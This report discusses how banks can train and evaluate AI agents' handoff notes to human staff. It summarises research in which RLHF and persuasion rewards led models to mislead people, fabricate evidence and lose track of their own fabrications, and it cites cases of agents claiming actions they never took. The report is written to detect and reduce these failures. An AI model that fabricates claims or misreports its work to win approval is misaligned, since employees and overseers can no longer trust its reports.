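*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can lead people to accept more of a model's wrong answers. RLHF usually trains a model on a reward that imitates people's ratings. In one experiment, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to judge each one. After the model was trained, people approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although it was hardly more often correct. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training.

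That evidence has since weakened. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and repeated one of the experiment's settings, but did not rerun the tests with people. According to the full account published by ICLR, a machine learning conference, the program that gave the rewards never saw the stories. The model saw only a shortened version, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to find the answer. With full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead.

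A grader that reads the agent's note without the case record has the same flaw as one that judges an answer without the story.

A later experiment explicitly rewarded a model for persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror and stated the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the change in that probability, regardless of the truth.

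Against a stubborn juror who began at 10%, the average change rose from 49 to 86 percentage points during training, and invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutor invented evidence in nearly every trial against this juror, compared with 73% of trials when it trained against a neutral one. A reader's scepticism therefore doesn't prevent a writer from inventing claims if the writer is rewarded for winning them over.

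Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to sway the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. As training went on, the model became worse at recognising its own fabrications as false when asked, so a confession might leave those fabrications out.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern in political persuasion. When extra training made models more persuasive, it also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to focus on facts and evidence, but it also lowered accuracy. A handoff note full of specific details may therefore win the receiver's trust even if some of those details are wrong.

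### Why satisfaction is a poor score

An employee who reads "confirmed" can close the case in a minute, and the customer leaves happy, so both would probably rate the note highly. The bank finds out about the second booking later, if at all.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured this difference with a shopping chatbot. They trained one version on simulated customers' ratings at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customers had learned something about how the purchase turned out. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. The first chatbot claimed that two of them did, while the second admitted that none did.

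The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people. In the table, utility is −1 for a product that fails the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
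| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they could not have shown which chatbot served people better. A bank that trained its agent on thumbs-up ratings of its notes would have the same problem.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

Real outcomes take time to observe, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them. The simulation must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, or the chatbot could improve its score by making false promises. At the bank, a simulated reply from the hotel should likewise be based on the facts of the case, not on the agent's note.

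Missing outcomes can also bias the training. The bank learns the truth the same day if a receiver checks with the hotel, but if the receiver pays because the note says "confirmed", the bank may never learn that there were two bookings, since the hotel keeps its money and the customer may not complain. If the software counts a refund as a success whenever no one reports a problem, it will reward the false note. The bank could avoid this by checking a random sample of paid refunds, at £10 per check, and training only on cases with a known answer.

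The bank can also invent cases. It could use software to create two separate bookings that look identical on the statement, then check whether the agent's note leads a reader to wrongly refund one of them. Because the bank created the case, it knows the right answer immediately. Invented cases may be simpler than real ones, so the bank still needs some settled cases from its records.

### Choosing the readers

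Planted errors can also train the reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems in two roles. They rewarded it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the *verifier*, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier trained on both kinds of solution and became harder to fool.

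People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only model readers. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which the developer must keep out of use. The helpful model was clearer but solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer.

Using a weaker model as the reader makes sense for handoffs because the agent has to write for someone who can't reconstruct the case. But one kind of reader is not enough. An expert who knows the £500 rule may decide well from a note that omits it, so the agent would never learn to include it. A beginner might need so much explanation that the note becomes too long for everyone else. The bank could train with a mix of readers and give extra weight to the worst result, so that a note has to work for new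 employees too.

Simulated readers may differ from employees in other ways. They read every word, while an employee with a queue of cases may stop after two lines. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, which a bank would not want its staff to do. A simulated reader may also decide badly after reading a good note. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) warns that a model can estimate a probability well and still choose badly, for example because it weighs the consequences incorrectly. If the simulated reader issues a refund after reading "60% likely" when it should have checked first, the agent may learn to exaggerate the doubt to make the reader check.

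The bank can test for this by giving the same few hundred notes to employees and to the simulated reader. If the employees and the simulated reader often choose different actions, the bank should correct the simulated reader before training the agent. It should repeat the comparison after training, because the agent may have learned wording that influences the simulated reader but not people.

### Reader decisions compared with claim-checking

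The two signals need different information and miss different faults.

| | Checking claims against the trajectory | Scoring the reader's decision |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A complete record of the agent's work | A known outcome and a realistic reader |
| When the score is ready | As soon as the agent has written the note | Once the outcome is known |
| What it can miss | Omissions and misleading emphasis | False statements that don't make the decision worse |

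Suppose the two charges are separate bookings, and the agent writes, "The hotel has confirmed two bookings", although it never called. The reader correctly refuses the refund without checking, so the note earns a perfect score despite the invented call. A claim-checker would find no call in the trajectory. A note that accurately reports both charges but omits the missing references would pass the claim-checker, but the reader's wrong refunds would lower its score.

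When both signals are available, the bank can withhold the reward for a good decision if the trajectory contradicts any claim in the note. Wei and colleagues found some support for combining signals this way. Their best compromise between persuasion and honesty used instructions on acceptable methods, a few honest examples, and a penalty for dishonest methods. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself.

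Training on readers' decisions works well for common cases with clear answers, such as disputed charges, where the bank may have thousands of settled examples. It is less useful for a suspected fraud that nobody resolves, or for a kind of case that occurs twice a year. In those cases the bank can still check each claim in the note against the agent's trajectory, but it needs people to judge what the note left out.

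## Testing whether a handoff works

A bank that has designed a template and trained its agent still doesn't know whether the notes help employees make better decisions. To find out, it should first score the notes, because that needs no employees. It should then run a controlled trial with a few dozen employees, and only after that measure the results in service, where bad notes would harm real customers.

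### Scoring the note

Bishop and colleagues scored reports in their game by adding the search effort still needed after a report to a weighted penalty for false statements. The bank can use the same measure if it times employees working without a note to learn how long each fact takes to find. The minutes in this table are invented.

| Fact | Minutes to find without a note | Minutes left with Note A | Minutes left with Note B |
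|---|---|---|---|
| Two charges of £640 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The card is frozen | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The duplicate is only a 60% inference | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The refund lacks the approval it needs | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The customer travels tomorrow and has no other card | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody has contacted the merchant | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 20 | 0 |

Note A saves five minutes, but it also claims falsely that the agent has confirmed the duplicate. That falsehood counts as eight minutes, with the researchers' weight of 3. The combined costs are:

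- Note A: 20 + 3 × 8 = 44
- no note: 25
- Note B: 0

By this measure, an employee is better off with no note than with Note A. The bank should check whether the result depends on the weight. With a weight of *w*, Note A's total is 20 + 8*w* minutes, which is more than the 25 for no note whenever *w* is above 0.625. At 0.625, the false statement adds five minutes, which cancels the five the note saves. The eight minutes are uncertain too, but at a weight of 3, Note A is still worse than no note if that fact takes more than 1 minute 40 seconds to find.

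However, minutes of searching don't measure harm. If Note B lost its "Blockers" line, its total would rise only to 5 minutes, still far better than no note, but the receiver might pay a refund that nobody approved. The bank should therefore mark some facts as critical and fail any note that omits one, whatever its total.

The score also doesn't count advice, which made up an average of 35% of the clauses in the reports that Bishop and colleagues collected. For example, it would leave out a remark that this hotel often enters phone bookings twice, even though that remark could settle the case.

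Because receivers have little time, a test can measure the minutes a note saves per 100 words, but this ratio is useful only alongside the total minutes saved. Bishop and colleagues warn that such a ratio can reward very short reports. Note B saves about 17 minutes per 100 words and Note A about 11, while the single line "Do not refund until the fraud team approves" saves five minutes in eight words, or about 63 per 100, and leaves out almost everything else.

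### Finding false statements automatically

People can score a few dozen notes by hand, but a bank that wants to test every new version of its agent needs software. The best evidence on how well software detects false statements comes from FaithDetector, a program Yang and colleagues built to check coding agents' reports.

FaithDetector scored 93% overall but found 87% of the unfaithful claims, which is the figure that matters most to a receiver. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%. FaithDetector's alarms were right 91% of the time. For every 100 unfaithful claims, it would therefore miss 13 and raise about nine false alarms.

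The checker correctly flagged one report that described a list with "infinite scroll", when the user had to press a button to load more. It wrongly flagged another that said an installation had created a certain file. The file had been absent before, and the installation, which normally creates it, had succeeded, but nobody had looked at the folder afterwards. A checker this strict might reject the bank agent's statement "I froze the card" because the agent never looked up the card's status after the card system reported success.

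The bank can also test the scoring method itself. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the work fixed and comparing an overstated report, an accurate one and an over-hedged one. For the hotel charges, these could be "I have confirmed a duplicate", "Probably a duplicate, but I have not seen the reference numbers" and "I can't say anything about these charges". Because the agent did the same work in each case, the score for the work should stay the same, and the score for the report should be highest for the accurate version. The over-hedged version shows whether the method rewards vagueness.

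### Finding omissions automatically

Language models are much worse at noticing what a note leaves out than what it adds or changes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this with pairs of clinical notes that differed in a single fact. A model scored both notes against the transcript. Across eight designs, the judges rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would give 50%.

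A bank usually has only one note to judge and no complete version to compare it with. On single notes, the design that flagged the most omissions caught 42% of the incomplete notes but also flagged 32% of the complete ones. Neither rewording the request nor asking eight times produced a usable test.

Checking worked better when software first extracted the facts from the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This method caught only 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones, but when it found an omission, it named the missing fact. In test cases, the bank knows the required facts in advance, so it can skip the extraction and ask narrow questions, such as "Does the note forbid the refund until the fraud team approves?"

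The question needs that precise wording because a check can miss a lost fact when traces of it remain in the note. When the clinical notes stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only one statement, even the best of the eight judges performed close to chance, and the fact-by-fact check failed too. A note that links to the fraud team's rules but no longer forbids the refund could pass the vaguer question "Does the note mention the fraud team?"

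The choice of judge also changes the result. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had five models judge the same customer-service conversations. GPT-5.4 passed 34% of the scenarios according to the strictest judge and 59% according to the most lenient. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, all five judges ranked the same three models at the top, so a judge may be more reliable for comparing two versions of an agent, provided the same judge scores both, than for deciding whether either is good enough.

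If the judge chooses between two notes side by side, the bank should show it each pair in both orders. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) found that GPT-6-Luna-Decisions picked whichever text came first in both orders for 46% of pairs, compared with 7% for Gemini-3.8-Flash.

### Testing the receiver

A handoff can fail even when the note is correct. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes receiving models that repeated an operation even though the handoff message correctly recorded it as done. Testing the message alone would have missed this. The researchers recommend checking the receiver's next action, which helps show whether the note lacked the information or the receiver failed to use it. The two faults need different fixes, because a better template won't help an employee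 who reads that a refund went out yesterday and issues it again.

The bank can test how well its own employees receive handoffs by giving them invented or settled cases with known answers, in a copy of its real software. Each case contains critical facts, such as the missing approval and tomorrow's trip. Some notes contain planted errors that the employee could find by checking the records, such as "three charges" when the statement shows two. Most notes should have no errors, because employees who expect one in every note will check more than they do at work.

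The software then randomly chooses which form of note each employee sees for each case. Comparing only Notes A and B would not show whether the fixed fields help, because the two notes differ in content as well as form. The bank needs all four combinations:

| | Paragraph | Nine fields |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | All six facts in fluent prose | Note B |
| Missing facts and a planted error | Note A | The content of Note A, spread over the fields |

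If the fields help only when the content is complete, the bank should improve the agent's accuracy before refining the layout. The lower right cell also tests whether a tidy form makes employees trust bad content more. A fifth group should get the conversation without a note, since the scores suggest that a bad note can be worse than none.

The bank can record four results for each case:

- whether the final decision was right
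- which critical facts the employee failed to act on
- whether the employee noticed the planted error, or reported an error that wasn't there
- how long the case took

Timing should continue until the case is finished. KC and Budathoki point out that a takeover without notes seems to take little effort at first, because the successor has little to read, but takes more later, when the successor repeats tests and works out again what the first agent intended. In their experiments, the total effort for the whole takeover was therefore the fairer measure.

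Measuring only how long decisions take favours careless ones. Suppose employees take two minutes with Note A and decide wrongly in 20% of cases, but take four minutes with Note B and decide wrongly in 10%. If their time costs £30 an hour and each wrong decision costs £200, the average cost per case is £1 + £40 = £41 with Note A and £2 + £20 = £22 with Note B. Choosing Note A because it is faster would therefore cost £19 more per case.

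### How many cases the trial needs

Suppose employees miss a critical fact in 20% of cases with the old note, and the bank wants to know whether the new note cuts this to 10%. The usual requirements are an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of cases in each group is then roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

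where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. With 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 cases per group. Rarer mistakes need far more. Detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900 cases per group.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but a careful employee may catch everything while a hurried one repeatedly misses the same kind of fact. If each employee handles *m* cases, the bank should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are. With 20 cases each and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 380 cases from about 20 employees. Giving every employee both kinds of note in random order removes much of this increase. But someone who has seen a "Blockers" field may then look for blockers in the paragraphs too, which would make the forms seem more alike than they are.

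Language models could act as receivers in thousands of cases overnight, so the bank can use them to discard poor designs before it asks for employees' time. It still needs to run the trial with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that language models are unreliable stand-ins for customers in tests of agents, and they could be unreliable stand-ins for employees for similar reasons.

### Cases that change hands more than once

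The employee who takes over the hotel case will probably write to the fraud team, so the bank should also test what reaches that team. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of AI agents in which each one left a note for the next. Some rules took several agents to work out. An early agent saw part of the evidence but didn't know it mattered, so it left it out of its note. The next agent then had nothing to compare its own observations with.

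Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. When the agents wrote from the full record instead, still within 300 characters, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the settings where it was largest. Rewording the request for the note did not help. According to the paper, a benchmark that scores only what one agent achieves can't detect this difference.

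This suggests including a few cases in the bank's trial where a fact becomes important only after the handoff. For example, the customer might mention a phone call from "the hotel" about the card number, and the fraud team might later learn that other guests received the same call. The bank can then compare a message the employee writes from the agent's note with one that software drafts from the full case record, to see which leads the fraud team to the right decision.

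### Measuring handoffs in service

A trial shows what employees do when they know they are being tested. Once the notes are in daily use, the bank can track four measures, though each can improve while the handoffs get worse.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions: how often the employee asks for something the customer has already said | Facts that the note lost or buried | Employees who trust a wrong note ask fewer questions. A useful read-back to the customer can look like repetition. |
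| Reopened cases: how often the customer returns with the same problem | Cases that the employee closed without solving | Customers who gain from a mistake don't return, and others may give up. |
| Reversed decisions: how often somebody later overturns what the employee did | Wrong refunds and refusals | The bank finds few mistakes if it reviews few decisions. New information can also overturn a decision that was right at the time. |
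| Audits against the trajectory | False statements and omissions that nobody noticed | An accurate note can still confuse the receiver, and the trajectory omits whatever the software didn't record. |

In the Taobao experiment, a company that tracked only repeat contacts would have missed the low ratings for chats the agent finished alone.

Comparing the measures reveals some of these errors. Fewer repeated questions probably mean that employees are getting what they need from the notes, provided audits find the notes as accurate as before. If audits find more false statements, employees may have stopped checking.

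Employee complaints can point auditors towards bad notes, but they reveal only the faults somebody noticed. In the coding sessions Yang and colleagues studied, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages while dealing with a false or unsupported claim, compared with 18% of messages in other sessions.

The bank also needs a fair comparison. If it introduces the new note everywhere on the same day, any change in results could be due to the season or a new refund policy. The same kind of weakness limits the nine-hospital study of I-PASS. The bank can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which teams use the new note, but it then needs more cases because colleagues influence each other.

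### When software counts the results

Few banks can pay people to read every conversation, so software usually does the counting, and its errors can hide an improvement. In the later study by Laskar and colleagues, 22 models chose the outcome of real contact-centre calls from 30 labels, such as "issue resolved" or "transferred". The best model was right on only 55% of calls. Models did better on yes-or-no questions about service quality, where the best reached 88%. A bank should therefore ask the model, "Did the employee ask for information the customer had already given?" instead of having it sort each case into one of many categories.

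Even software that is 88% accurate will misstate the rate of a rare event. Suppose employees repeat a question in 10% of conversations, and the software is wrong 12% of the time whether or not they do. It will report a rate of 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.12, or 19.6%. If a better note halves the true rate to 5%, the software will report 15.8%, and the bank will see a drop of only about a fifth. To correct for this, people can label a random sample of the same conversations and measure how often the software misses a repeated question and how often it reports one that didn't happen.

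### What customer-service benchmarks score

A bank choosing an agent may look at published benchmarks first, but the main ones for customer service hardly test handoffs. *τ-bench* is a widely used test in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and has to follow a company's policies. It contains 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. According to *Lost in Simulation*, an agent passes a task if it meets two conditions:

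- The final database is identical to the correct one.
- The agent's replies contain all the required information, which a program checks by searching them for set pieces of text.

Neither condition covers what the agent writes to the person taking over. If the bank's case were a τ-bench task, the agent would leave the same database and get the same score whether it transferred the case with Note A or Note B. Searching the notes for specific text would not help much, because "640" appears in both.

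The test doesn't directly grade the decision to transfer either. An agent that transfers too early fails if it leaves a required change undone. But when the correct outcome requires no database change, an agent that refuses the request can end with the same records as one that transfers the customer to a person. The test's successor, τ²-bench, has a similar gap. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the τ²-bench score as the share of conversations whose final state fully satisfies the customer's request.

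Two evaluations from the communications company Dialpad grade whether a transfer was appropriate. For the one with five judges, Laskar and colleagues extracted common workflows from about 350,000 real transcripts and built 500 test scenarios from them. To pass, the agent must solve the problem, transfer it appropriately or correctly treat it as out of scope. It must also follow the workflow and the safety rules, and must not claim an action it didn't take.

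The judges rate six aspects of each conversation: task completion, workflow, use of tools, safety rules, communication and efficiency. None of these specifically covers what the agent tells the person who takes over. A judge might mark down an agent for a poor summary under one of these headings, but the published criteria don't require it. The conversation also ends at the transfer, so nobody has to continue the case.

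Dialpad's later evaluation keeps the same verdict for transfers. In a separate task, judges rate AI-written summaries and action items for faithfulness, completeness and whether they follow the instructions. This is closer to grading a handoff note, but nobody uses the summaries to make a decision. A summary could be rated highly for completeness even if it didn't mention the missing approval until its last line.

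Benchmark developers could close the gap by continuing the case after the transfer. A second person or model would receive only the note and the tools an employee has, and the program would compare the database when they finished. In the hotel case, a receiver who followed Note A would issue the £640 refund without the fraud team's approval. That payment would appear in the final database, and τ-bench's existing comparison would mark the task as failed.
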